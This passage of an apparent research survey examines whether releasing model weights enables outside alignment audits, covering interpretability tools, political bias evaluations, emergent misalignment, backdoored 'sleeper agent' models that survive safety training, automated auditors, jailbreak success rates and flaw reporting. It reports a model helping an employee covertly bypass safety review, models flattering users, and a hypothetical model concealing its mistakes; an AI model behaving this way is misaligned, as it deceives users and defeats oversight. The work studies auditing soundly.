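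Karvonen and colleagues then gave an AI agent the original conversation and asked it to predict whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. Three tools that read internal activity, all of which had helped auditors find planted behaviours, did not improve the predictions. This held for the two models studied and three families of predicting agent. The tools usually described both the feature in the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but one tool's outputs stated that the feature caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that changed it.

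Unlike an audit, the task did not require the agent to discover which behaviour to explain. Karvonen and colleagues also barred the agent from intervening in the model, since it could then have found the answer by trying the edit. Still, theirs is the most direct comparison so far, and it gives no reason to expect that success with planted behaviour will carry over to behaviour that was not planted.

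### What outsiders have found in released models

The best-documented undisclosed disposition in a released model is the tendency of DeepSeek's models to repeat Chinese Communist Party narratives. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models and four American ones. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as the American models did. On one set of questions, DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with the party's misleading claims in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*).

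CAISI found a wider gap between languages in Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. Using a larger set of questions, CAISI reported that the model's answers agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. The two evaluations used different questions, so their percentages are not comparable. A reviewer who tested only in English would have seen little of this agreement.

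CAISI has a stake in the outcome. The Commerce Secretary presented its DeepSeek report as proof that "American AI dominates". But the weights are public, so a sceptic in any country can check its findings by asking the same models political questions and counting the answers.

All of these findings came from asking the models questions, which a customer of DeepSeek's or Moonshot's API could also have done. The weights helped CAISI establish where the censorship came from. An outsider who meets a refusal through an API can't easily tell whether it came from the model or a company's filter. CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own computers, so Ticong concludes that the bias is in the model itself. CAISI again used downloaded weights for its later *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), and warned that tests through the companies' APIs might give different results, especially for security and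 safeguards.

CAISI has also checked developers' claims about ability. In DeepSeek's own tests, its V4 Pro model performed about as well as American models released about two months earlier. CAISI tested the model itself in April 2026, partly on problems it had never published, and estimated the gap at about eight months. This check also required only running the model, not examining its internals.

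Karvonen and colleagues found a conversation that bears more directly on alignment, in which an open-weight model helped an employee covertly get round a safety review and legal oversight. By editing the prompt, they traced this behaviour to an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold". A complete investigation cost $1 to $2 and needed only the model's inputs and outputs. The researchers selected this example by hand, so it doesn't show how common the behaviour is.

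Outsiders have also learned how easily a model's alignment can change. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that training a model on a narrow task can make it misaligned on unrelated ones, which they called emergent misalignment. They retrained OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The retrained model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, saying for example that AI should enslave humans. On a short list of questions chosen to bring out the effect, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. GPT-4o is a closed model, and they retrained it through OpenAI's paid service, so the discovery did not depend on published weights.

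The follow-up work did use open weights. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner and colleagues retrained small open models on harmful advice, including bad medical advice. The models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared even in one with only half a billion weights. A very small change to the weights could also produce it, which makes its mechanism easier to study. OpenAI's service would have let the researchers repeat the experiment but not examine what had changed inside the model.

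None of these findings shows a hidden aim. Shone and Dunlap's work on unlearning is perhaps still the clearest case in which outsiders needed white-box access. They found signs that public models had kept hazardous facts they appeared to have lost.

### One counterexample and 10,000 clean tests

Audits are better at refuting alignment claims than at confirming them. For example, Kimi K2 Thinking's scores of 26% and 7% would refute a claim that it gives the same political answers in every language, however consistent its answers were on other subjects. Published weights make such counterexamples easier to confirm because anyone can run the same input through the same model.

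Clean tests can only limit how often the model fails. Suppose a model passes 10,000 independent tests, drawn at random from the queries that people really send. If its true failure rate is *q*, the probability of passing them all is (1 − *q*)^10,000. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the tests leave plausible at the usual 95% level:

(1 − *q*)^10,000 = 0.05, so *q* ≈ 3/10,000

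If the model answers a billion similar queries a day, that rate still allows up to 300,000 failures a day. To lower the limit to one a day, testers would need to run about three billion tests without a failure.

Even that limit applies only to the kind of query the testers sampled. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious hacking requests that CAISI gave it. CAISI then gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software, without the openly malicious wording, and it refused none. The first test alone would have been fairly reassuring. A joint British and American evaluation of Kimi K3, which CAISI also published, found that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

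White-box methods could in principle avoid the sampling problem, but in theory a trainer can plant behaviour that cannot feasibly be found by inspecting the weights.

The audit results also affect how much the public can infer when no one reports a flaw. Suppose again that a model has a 20% chance of a serious flaw before anyone looks, and that competent people certainly look and publish whatever they find. If they detect flaws as often as AuditBench's agent did with text completion, the absence of a report lowers the probability of a flaw to about 10%. If they detect flaws only as often as the agent did on the hardest group of models, the probability falls to 16%.

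## Who examines released models

The last calculation assumed that competent people look for a flaw and publish whatever they find. The Attention premise is that enough of them do look, and it is easy to overrate because the best-known figures about open models measure something else. It helps to distinguish people who download a model from those who run it, those who study it, and those who audit its alignment by searching systematically for aims or behaviour that the developer did not intend or disclose. Only audits provide direct evidence about an alignment claim, and very few people do them.

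### From downloads to audits

Most open models reach the public through Hugging Face. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 prominent language models there and counted 2.04 billion downloads by March 2026, six times the total a year earlier. Each download is a request for a model's files, and many requests come from software rather than people. A program that fetches a model every time its developers test a change can make thousands of requests. The count can also understate use, since a company may download a model once and then serve it to millions of customers.

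In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) used Hugging Face's internal records to count at most one download per user per day. They counted 2.2 billion downloads of models of all kinds between June 2020 and August 2025. Some old models still had suspiciously high totals. For example, the automatic tests for vLLM, a program for running language models, keep downloading OPT-125M, a tiny Meta model from 2022 that hardly anyone uses. More than half of the 1.88 million models on the site had fewer than 200 total downloads, so the typical released model has few users of any kind.

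Nobody has a good count of the people who run open models themselves, but r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own computers, gives one indication. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) found that 61,408 people commented there between March 2023 and January 2025. In a sample of the busier threads, at least half of the participants commented only once. Members wanted privacy, a tool that no company could change or withdraw, a way round companies' restrictions, and a chance to experiment. They compare models and share tests, so they would soon notice a model that wrote bad code or refused harmless requests. But they can get everything they want from a model without searching it for a hidden aim.

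Researchers are a smaller but still large group. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, used text-classifying software to search 21 million research papers. Researchers reported using a language model in about 45,000 papers from the first half of 2026, and in about 32,000 of those they used at least one from a mainly open-weight family. These figures include many kinds of use, such as a political scientist having Qwen sort newspaper articles by topic or an engineer comparing five models' scores on a mathematics test.

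For *The Use of Open Models in Research* (2025), Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles of Georgetown University read 258 papers from 2019 to 2024 whose experiments required access to model weights. In 67% of the papers, researchers retrained a model, usually on new data to make it better at some task. In 27%, they examined its internals. These shares are rough because the sample consists of well-cited papers that mention a model in the title or abstract. The 27% also includes work unrelated to alignment.

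There is no direct count of auditors. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that about 600 people worldwide worked full-time on technical AI safety, or one for every hundred people who had commented on r/LocalLLaMA. The field has probably grown since. But many of the 600 study other problems or work on closed models inside AI companies, so the number who search released weights for undisclosed aims must be well below the total.

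### The models that researchers choose

Researchers also give some models more attention than others. Dunivin separated papers that used a single model family, where the choice shows the researchers' preference, from papers that used several, often to compare them. The table gives each family's share of the papers in the first half of 2026.

| Model family | Papers using one family | Papers using several |
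|---|---|---|
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama (Meta) | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek | 3.0% | 26.2% |
| Gemma (Google) | 1.9% | 14.6% |
| Mistral | 0.8% | 12.1% |
| GPT-OSS (OpenAI) | 0.7% | 6.4% |
| Kimi (Moonshot) | 0.1% | 4.8% |

Moonshot makes some of the strongest open-weight models, but only 19 papers relied on Kimi alone. Another 1,382 included Kimi alongside other model families. These figures predate Kimi K3, so they don't measure the attention K3 has received.

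Each model family also includes a wide range of sizes, and the small models get most of the attention. About three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion weights. By May 2026 the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion weights, had 108 million downloads, while the standard 235-billion version had 4.4 million. Scientists also favor small models. Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, found that in 2024 nearly three quarters of the AI models scientists adopted had fewer than a billion weights, and that the average new model was 6.9 times as large as the average adopted one. Their figures include image-recognition models, which tend to be small, so the gap may be different for language models alone.

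Interpretability researchers have practical reasons to work on small models too. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, they mainly validate new kinds of sparse autoencoder on models of one or two billion weights. For models above 10 billion weights, the main ready-made autoencoders are Gemma Scope and its successor, which Google DeepMind built for Google's Gemma models. Anyone who wants to use sparse autoencoders on another large model will probably have to train them first.

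Alignment research follows the same pattern. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion weights can tell when someone is evaluating them. Kimi K3 is 40 times as large as the biggest of these models. Cammarata's work on neurons, which extends to Kimi K3, is an exception. Studies of small models will miss any disposition that appears only in very large ones.

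### When a newer model appears

Researchers' attention to a released model also fades. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, tracked 62 language models through more than 108,000 papers that cited them. Scientists' use of a model typically rose, peaked and then fell as newer models came out. Models released in 2019 peaked after about 4.0 years, and those released in 2023 after about 1.5. The time a model spent above half its peak use fell by 23% with each later year of release. Whether a model's weights were public made little difference to these patterns.

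Trišović left out models whose use was still rising, which could make recent models look shorter-lived than they are. But the trend remained when she restricted the sample to models with a longer record. A bigger problem is that she counted papers that use a model as a research tool, and auditors might behave differently.

Ordinary users seem to switch even faster. OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models, publishes monthly data on its ten most-used open models. Lambert and Brand report that Meta's share of this traffic fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August, meaning that no Llama model remained in the top ten. Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter's figures because its customers may not be typical. Still, Lee and colleagues cite earlier research that described Hugging Face users as nomadic, moving to each new model that beats the last,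 much as bounty hunters move to newly opened programmes.

Researchers have been slower than users to move on from Llama. It still appeared in 41.3% of the papers that covered more than one model family in the first half of 2026, and AuditBench uses Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta released in December 2024. So a good deal of the most careful work is on a model that many users have replaced, while the newest models mostly appear in comparisons of test scores.

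Scrutiny is still useful years after a model's release. Nobody can withdraw published weights, so a researcher in 2030 can run the same model that was released in 2024, and people who built products on it may still depend on it. But timing matters when a lack of reports is treated as reassuring. Heartbleed went unnoticed for two years in a software library that remained in wide use. If a flaw in a language model takes as long to find, many researchers may have moved to another model before anyone finds it.

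### What it costs to examine a large model

Cost is one reason for the preference for small models. Stanford HAI gives Kimi K3's size as 2.8 trillion weights. Stored at 4 bits each, or half a byte, they take up

2.8 × 10¹² × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes

or 1.4 terabytes. Nvidia's H200, a type of accelerator (a chip designed for AI calculations), has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone fill ten of them with only 10 gigabytes to spare. The model needs more memory than that to keep track of a long conversation. Since a standard server holds eight H200s, a researcher would in practice need two servers. If each chip cost $3 an hour to rent, a price assumed here for illustration, the sixteen would cost about $1,150 a day.

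Other tasks need far more memory, as this table shows for a model of the same size.

| Task | Bytes per weight | Total memory | H200s needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run it at 4 bits per weight | 0.5 | 1.4 TB | 10 |
| Run it at 16 bits per weight | 2 | 5.6 TB | 40 |
| Retrain every weight by a common method | 16 | 44.8 TB | 318 |

Retraining takes so much memory because the computer has to store several extra numbers for each weight, such as the size and direction of its recent changes. Researchers can avoid most of this by leaving the original weights alone and training a small adapter, as Shenoy and colleagues did with Llama, though they must still load the whole model. Compressing the model also saves memory, but it rounds the weights, so unless the developer released the compressed version, the auditor is examining a slightly different model from the published one.

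Recording a model's internal activity requires storage as well as memory. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers, or stages of calculation, and passes 8,192 numbers from each layer to the next. At two bytes per number, saving them takes about 1.3 megabytes per token. A million tokens, roughly the length of eight novels, would take about 1.3 terabytes, not including the activity of individual neurons.

Some methods are too demanding to run even on small models. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes experiments that each ran on a single accelerator. One method for tracing a model's calculations was too demanding for the researchers to use on models with seven and eight billion weights, even with 80 gigabytes of memory.

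People who only need a model's replies can avoid these costs by paying a hosting company for each request. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) points out that hosting has become cheaper and that free software now handles much of running and analysing models. But hosting companies normally return text, sometimes with probabilities, and not the internal activity that gives white-box access its advantage.

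Governments have tried to provide some of the computing that outside researchers lack. In January 2024 the US National Science Foundation started a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives free computing time to researchers and teachers in the United States, mostly at universities and non-profit organisations. Companies donate some of the computing. Britain and the European Union run similar schemes for their own researchers through the AI Research Resource and the EuroHPC supercomputers. The National Deep Inference Fabric, at Northeastern University in Boston, is closer to what an auditor needs, because it runs large open models on its own machines and lets researchers record and alter the models' internal activity over the internet.

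Applicants for general-purpose schemes compete with researchers in medicine, climate and many other fields. Eligibility usually depends on where a researcher works, so someone at a Kenyan university could not normally apply to the American, British or European scheme without a partner there.

A Cornell professor argues in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026) that volunteers who write open-source software contribute only their time, while training a model also requires large spending on hardware and energy. An audit costs much less than training, but auditors, unlike volunteer programmers, must also pay for computing when a model is too large to run on their own computers.

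### What open weights make possible

Even so, closed models would not necessarily get more outside scrutiny. Miller and colleagues sorted research on language models into eight kinds of use. Five were impossible without the weights, two mostly required them, and one, sending prompts and reading the replies, did not. They also read 137 papers that used closed models, and in nearly all of them the researchers had only sent prompts.

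Some of the research that required access to model weights bears on alignment. In one study, researchers altered single layers of a model and found that even minor changes could lead to misaligned answers about biotechnology and finance. In another, researchers used a model's internals to design images that controlled its output more than 80% of the time. These attacks could break the model's safeguards or extract information from the conversation.

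Universities benefit most from open models. Nearly 90% of the 258 papers had an author at an academic institution and about half had one at a company, though academics are also more likely to publish their findings. The Cornell professor calls open models "a lifeline for academic research", including his own. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), written by an international group of researchers, similarly lists easier safety research among the benefits of open weights.

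Small models also make research more affordable for students and for researchers in poorer countries. A model with seven billion weights takes up 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits each, so it fits on many laptops, and nobody needs a company's permission to examine it. A student anywhere can repeat a published experiment on it. There is less evidence that many people in poorer countries do so. In the sample that Miller and colleagues collected, 64% of the papers had an author at an American organisation and 38% had one at a Chinese organisation, with some papers counted in both groups. The sample mostly covers research in English, which probably exaggerates the American share.

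Chinese researchers may be especially well placed to examine Chinese models. Dunivin estimates that in 2026, 37.1% of their papers using a single model family chose a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9.2% of such papers with no visible link to China. They are also more likely to notice behaviour that appears mainly in Chinese, such as Kimi K2 Thinking's agreement with party talking points, though they may not feel free to publish such a finding.

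### Employers and funders

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, make an economist's case for open weights. They write the expertise available for checking AI as

*S*(total) = *S*(firm) + Ω × *S*(public)

where *S*(firm) is the expertise inside the developer, *S*(public) is the expertise outside it, and Ω runs from 0 for a completely closed model to 1 for a completely open one. They expect openness to make checking cheaper because anyone can test a developer's claims, and to expose a model to a wider variety of uses. The formula also shows the limit of the argument. A developer can raise Ω by publishing the weights, but if few outsiders have the skills, multiplying a small number by 1 still gives a small number.

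Inside and outside expertise also overlap. Goodfire sells interpretability, and Shone and Dunlap were Anthropic fellows. Google DeepMind supplies the main ready-made tools for large open models, and some of the best-known independent evaluators now have staff inside the companies they assess. The Cornell professor also works for Google DeepMind, which he discloses in a footnote, where he says he intentionally does not discuss Google.

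Some advocates of openness have ties to organisations that release models. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025) reports the conclusions of a meeting that Mozilla and Columbia University held in San Francisco, including that openness can improve safety by enabling independent scrutiny. Six of the report's twenty named authors worked for such organisations: Meta, Mistral, Google DeepMind, Hugging Face, Ai2 and EleutherAI.

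Researchers have other financial ties to developers. Microsoft, the Sloan Foundation and Open Philanthropy funded Trišović's study of models' lifespans, and OpenAI provided free use of its models. Open Philanthropy was for years the largest charitable funder of AI safety research. There is no sign that this support affected her results, and a funder would have little reason to object to a study of citations. An audit that alleged hidden behavior in a funder's own model would strain the relationship more.

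Ties can also encourage scrutiny. A developer has a commercial reason to find faults in a rival's model, and it can examine published weights without permission. Much of the evidence about undisclosed behaviour in Chinese models comes from an American government agency. But rivals have little to gain from spending months on a competitor's model and reporting that they found nothing wrong, even though such reports would make a lack of known flaws informative.

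Catalini and colleagues expect expertise to become more concentrated, with the best-paid experts moving to a few large firms that check AI systems' work and insure customers against mistakes. Everyone else would have to rely on automated checks. This forecast comes from an economic model, but it fits a field with hundreds of specialists and a few very rich employers.

### The volunteer's dilemma

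A model with a million possible reviewers will not necessarily receive more review than a model with ten. In the volunteer's dilemma, a game the sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed in 1985, adding potential volunteers does not make it more likely that someone will volunteer.

Suppose that *n* people could each audit a model. An audit costs the person who does it *c*, and everyone gains *b* as soon as anyone does it, with *b* larger than *c*. Someone who audits therefore ends up with *b* − *c*. Someone who waits gets *b* for nothing, unless all the others wait as well, in which case nobody gets anything. Let *q* be the probability that each person waits. The two choices are equally attractive when

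*b* − *c* = *b*(1 − *q*^(*n*−1)), so *q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n*−1))

At this value of *q* nobody can do better by behaving differently. The chance that all *n* people wait, so that no audit takes place, is

*q*^*n* = (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1))

If the cost is a fifth of the benefit (*c*/*b* = 0.2), each person in a group of two audits the model 80% of the time, and the chance that neither does is 4%. In a group of ten, each audits it 16% of the time, because each expects somebody else to, and the chance that nobody does rises to about 17%. In a very large group, that chance approaches 20%. The average number of audits stays at about 1.6 regardless of group size.

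Catalini and colleagues reach a similar result for companies that use AI and choose how much checking to do. Each company pays for its own checks, but everyone shares the benefits, such as better tools and knowledge of what goes wrong. A company that bears only a small fraction of the harm from a failure will therefore check far less than would be best for society, and the amount of checking approaches zero as that fraction does.

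Diekmann's game makes several assumptions that do not hold for research. Its players are identical, but a laboratory with its own accelerators and trained staff can audit a model much more cheaply than a hobbyist. The players also decide without seeing what others do, while researchers read one another's papers and can notice that nobody has examined a particular model. Finally, the game assumes that one audit is enough, but even with the best tools on AuditBench, about two audits in five missed the planted behaviour.

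The players also receive no pay or credit. Suppose an auditor also gets a private reward *r*, such as a salary, a publication or the satisfaction of embarrassing a rival. Auditing now yields *b* − *c* + *r*. If *r* is greater than *c*, each player does better by auditing, whatever the others do, and the dilemma disappears. OpenSSL's paid developers and Google's security staff were in this position.

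But the reward depends on the kind of audit. A researcher who discovers a hidden aim in a popular model will become well known, and one who invents a new method can publish it. Someone who applies existing methods to the latest Qwen model and finds nothing will have trouble getting a journal interested, and someone who repeats that audit will have even more trouble. For this routine work *r* may well be smaller than *c*, so the dilemma could persist for the checks that the strong form of the many-eyes argument relies on.

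The size of *b* also depends on the model's reputation. People who believe a model is sound expect little benefit from another audit. If each of them takes the absence of bad news as a sign that others have looked, they may all become confident in a model that nobody has audited.

### AI systems as reviewers

AI systems could change this by making review much less work. In a group of ten, cutting *c*/*b* from 0.2 to 0.02 lowers the chance that nobody acts from 17% to about 1.3%. Changing the size of the group could not lower it nearly as much.

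This has already begun in software. In November 2024 Google reported finding 26 flaws in open-source projects by using a language model to write fuzz-testing programs. One, in OpenSSL, had probably been there for about two decades, so it had gone unnoticed through both Heartbleed and the paid audits that followed. In October 2026 the developers of the programming language PHP, which an estimated 70% of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found them in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches*. Anderson suspected that many flaws survive in the dull parts of a product, and AI systems can read those parts without losing interest.

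Anyone can usually check a reported software flaw by running the attack. Alignment findings are harder to confirm. A transcript in which a model lies to a user may reveal a hidden aim, but the model may also have misunderstood the task or treated it as fiction.

The best-known automated alignment auditor is Petri, which Anthropic released as open-source software in October 2025. A researcher describes a situation in a few sentences, such as the tested model discovering fraud while working for a company. An auditor model then acts out the situation, writing the user's messages and simulated results for any tools the tested model tries to use. A judge model reads the whole conversation and scores it for deception, flattery and other unwanted behaviour. Anthropic's researchers first tried Petri on 14 models, using 111 of these descriptions.

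Petri only exchanges messages with the tested model, so it works on both closed and open models. It removes much of the labour of an audit but not the cost of running the tested model. The savings can be large for models that are cheap to run. Karvonen and colleagues paid at most $2 per automated investigation. At that price, 10,000 investigations would cost $20,000, less than most researchers earn in a year.

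The savings are worth less if every audit misses the same flaws. Suppose an auditor model can never recognise 30% of serious flaws, and has a 50% chance of catching each of the others in any one audit. A single audit misses 65% of all serious flaws. Ten audits reduce that to just over 30%, and further audits find almost nothing more. Anyone who looked only at the number of audits would greatly overestimate how well the audited model had been tested. Catalini and colleagues warn of this kind of false confidence, in which AI checkers make more work appear verified but share the weaknesses of the systems they check.

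Using auditor models from several developers should help if the models differ enough. However, developers train their models on much of the same public text. Some companies also accuse rivals of distillation, which means training a model on another model's output, though the Cornell professor notes that the evidence is disputed. A distilled model may inherit the original's blind spots, in which case using it as a second auditor adds little.

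Some audits also depend on large AI developers. Petri comes from Anthropic, the AuditBench agent ran on an Anthropic model, and the people who audited PHP relied on OpenAI and Google. A developer can change its model or raise the price. It can also refuse certain requests, as commercial models did when Hugging Face asked for help with its attack logs. An auditor may have to request manipulative or dangerous-looking test messages, which safeguards can block. Researchers can instead use an open-weight model as the auditor, though it will be somewhat less capable than the best closed models.

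People can measure an AI reviewer's errors if they know the right answers for a sample of cases. In Dunivin's study of a simpler task, the researchers labelled 150 passages by hand and compared their labels with a DeepSeek model's before letting it label 1,500. The two sets of labels agreed closely. Planted behaviours offer a similar, though imperfect, check on automated auditors.

Human experts would still have to interpret the results. If automated auditors ran 10,000 investigations of a new model and flagged 5% of them, experts would have 500 transcripts to read. At half an hour each, that would take one expert more than six weeks of full-time work, and developers release important new models more often than that.

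## What happens after a flaw is found in a released model

Suppose one of those 500 transcripts reveals that a popular open-weight model has a real hidden aim, which is to conceal its mistakes whenever a user asks it to check its work. For the Correction premise to hold, the expert must publish this finding, and it must lead to repair or restraint. Anderson's theorem assumes that developers fix each flaw as soon as someone finds it. Software developers often don't manage this, but they have a routine for getting repairs to users. For released models, nearly every step of that routine is missing or works badly.

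### How a software flaw gets fixed

Google told the OpenSSL team about Heartbleed privately, before anyone published a warning. Many serious software flaws are reported in a similar way, which security researchers call coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the program's maintainers and keeps the flaw secret while they reproduce it and write a patch, a small change to the code. If the flaw affects several companies' products, an organization such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can alert all of them. The maintainers then publish the patch with a list of affected versions and a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a shared public catalogue. Users install the update, or their computers do so automatically.

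Someone who finds a software flaw needs to keep it secret only until a patch is released, because users can then protect themselves. The most popular sites did so quickly after Heartbleed.

### Whom to tell

An expert who finds a flaw may not know where to report it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 of the best-known systems for reporting AI flaws. Four belong to AI developers (two to OpenAI and one each to Anthropic and Google) and take reports only about the company's own products. The other eight, which include security agencies and incident databases, take reports about any system. Many AI researchers whom Longpre and colleagues spoke to had not heard of the available channels, and people often post flaws on social media instead. The forms have between 7 and 53 fields, and only three of the systems allow anonymous reports. Longpre and colleagues consider AI flaw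 reporting decades behind software flaw reporting.

These systems are especially poorly suited to reporting alignment flaws. Most of the developers' forms are for vulnerabilities, a term from computer security, and one of OpenAI's is for safety incidents, which have already happened. If a model conceals its mistakes without any attacker's help and has not yet caused known harm, safety engineers call that a hazard. Five of the 12 systems accept reports of hazards, but none of the four developer forms do. The survey also includes no forms from Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot, which publish many of the most widely used open models, though they may have forms it didn't cover.

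An earlier proposal that Longpre also led, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), called for standard report forms, developer programmes that accept reports of all kinds of flaws, and a shared system for passing those reports on. It also asked developers for a "safe harbour", a promise not to punish people who test models in good faith. Researchers who run a downloaded model need this promise less, since they have no account for the developer to close. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how a shared system could sort reports by subject, so that Meta, for example, could subscribe to everything tagged "Llama 3.3".

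FLARE-AI puts much of this into practice with an open-source form that has six required questions and can send one report to several developers, agencies and databases at once. Hugging Face helped develop it, which matters for open models because so many people download them there. Hugging Face could put a warning on a model's download page even if the developer never replied. But submitting the form doesn't oblige anyone to act, and Longpre and colleagues do not address flaws that pass from one model to versions retrained by other people, which they leave for future work.

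### Why there is no patch

The Heartbleed repair added one check, and any programmer could read the changed lines and see that the rest of OpenSSL was the same as before. A developer who wants to stop a model concealing its mistakes usually has to retrain it, which can change a vast number of weights. Outsiders can list every weight that changed, but they can't tell from the list whether retraining removed the aim of concealing mistakes. They have to audit the model again, with all the uncertainty of the first audit.

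Even a perfect repair would not reach the copies that people already have. AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, points out that a developer who releases weights permanently loses the ability to detect misuse, improve safeguards, control access and withdraw the model. When Z.ai announced its GLM-5.3 model in August 2026, it acknowledged that it would be unable to control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A developer can publish a corrected model, but users have to hear about it and choose to switch. Many hobbyists run open models because their providers can't change them, which AISI counts as an advantage, but this also means providers can't repair the copies those hobbyists use.

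Closed models are much easier to repair. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users excessively. Users posted examples, and three days later the company began restoring the previous version. Outside critics with only black-box access had changed a developer's behaviour within days, and OpenAI could make the repair quickly because it controlled every copy.

Retrained versions of open models add to the difficulty. The original developer does not control these versions, and their makers range from large companies to hobbyists who publish under a username and may lose interest. Related models also do not necessarily share a flaw. *R1dacted* (2025) reports a test using 10,030 prompts that tend to trigger censorship in DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model that contributed to R1's training, censored its answers to only 13.4% of them. Somebody therefore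 has to test each member of a model family, whereas OpenSSL's developers could tell from the code which versions had Heartbleed.

The value of a corrected version therefore depends on how many people adopt it. Suppose a model does something seriously wrong in one conversation out of 1,000, and its corrected successor in one out of 100,000. If everyone switches, failures fall by a factor of 100. If only 80% of conversations move to the new version, the average failure rate is

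0.8 × 1/100,000 + 0.2 × 1/1,000 ≈ 1/4,800

so failures fall by a factor of less than five, and the old copies cause 96% of those that remain.

Many users switch models quickly, as Llama's disappearance from OpenRouter's ten most-used open models showed, so developers can fix much in the next release. The share of false claims on Moonshot's own stress test fell from 23.4% for Kimi K3 to 8.3% for Kimi K3.1 Pro (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*), but anyone who still runs K3 has the old error rate.

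Users, buyers and regulators can also drop a flawed model without waiting for a new one. This works well if the flaw mainly hurts the model's users, since a company that learns its model conceals mistakes has good reason to replace it, but it works badly if the flaw helps people hurt others. Amodei made this point about a ban on Chinese open-weight models that American officials were reportedly considering. In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, he argued that barring American businesses from using these models would do nothing about misuse, because legitimate businesses are unlikely to misuse them.

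### Repairs by outsiders

People other than the original developer can try to retrain an open-weight model if they dislike something about it. After users noticed that DeepSeek's R1 avoided or slanted its answers on subjects sensitive to the Chinese government, the AI search company Perplexity responded by retraining the model. It published the new weights in February 2025, about a month after R1 came out. Perplexity reports in the model's description, *R1 1776*, that the retraining removed the censorship and preserved R1's reasoning ability. The company tested the new model on more than 1,000 examples in several languages, using both people and language models to judge whether it evaded the question.

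Independent work supports Perplexity's claim only in part. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes retrained versions of R1 that kept their reasoning ability and refused fewer political questions. But *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) compared two forms of a 70-billion-weight version of Perplexity's model, one with 16 bits per weight and one compressed to 8, and found that the compressed model refused to discuss ten groups of topics that the uncompressed model did not refuse. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the compressed model replied that it could not answer.

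The researchers saw similar censorship in Perplexity's own API. An engineer at the company confirmed that the API ran the compressed model, while the company had evaluated the uncompressed one during development. Compression, meant only to save computing, had therefore brought back some of the censorship after Perplexity's tests. Outsiders could trace the censorship to compression because they could run both versions of the model.

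Censorship is also an unusually easy flaw to target. People knew roughly which questions triggered it and could write accurate answers to train on. Someone trying to remove a hidden aim may not know when the model acts on it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to misbehave only when a particular trigger appeared, then tried to remove the behaviour with standard safety training, but it persisted in their largest models. Training against examples of the misbehaviour could even backfire by teaching the model to recognise its real trigger more precisely and behave well the rest of the time, which a developer might have mistaken for a successful repair.

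Outsiders may also disagree with a developer about what needs fixing. Perplexity treated R1's censorship as a fault, but DeepSeek had trained the model under Chinese state rules that required it. Access to the weights let Perplexity remove the censorship, and it also lets other people train out a model's safeguards. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI warned that users who host an open-weight model can bypass its safeguards, even if those safeguards resist jailbreaks well.

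### Publishing a flaw that attackers can use

Attackers can download the same weights as reviewers, so the dispute over misuse is also relevant to public scrutiny. In his July statement, Amodei argued that open-weight models may carry more risk than closed ones because safeguards are very hard to add, use is very hard to monitor, and nobody can withdraw the models. He was especially worried about biology, where he thought a capable model might help someone make a weapon quickly, while defences would take years even in the best case.

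Two months later, his company's researchers made a similar argument about hacking. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They concluded that the weak safeguards significantly increased the hacking ability available to malicious people, but accepted that defenders could also benefit. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had initially given Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

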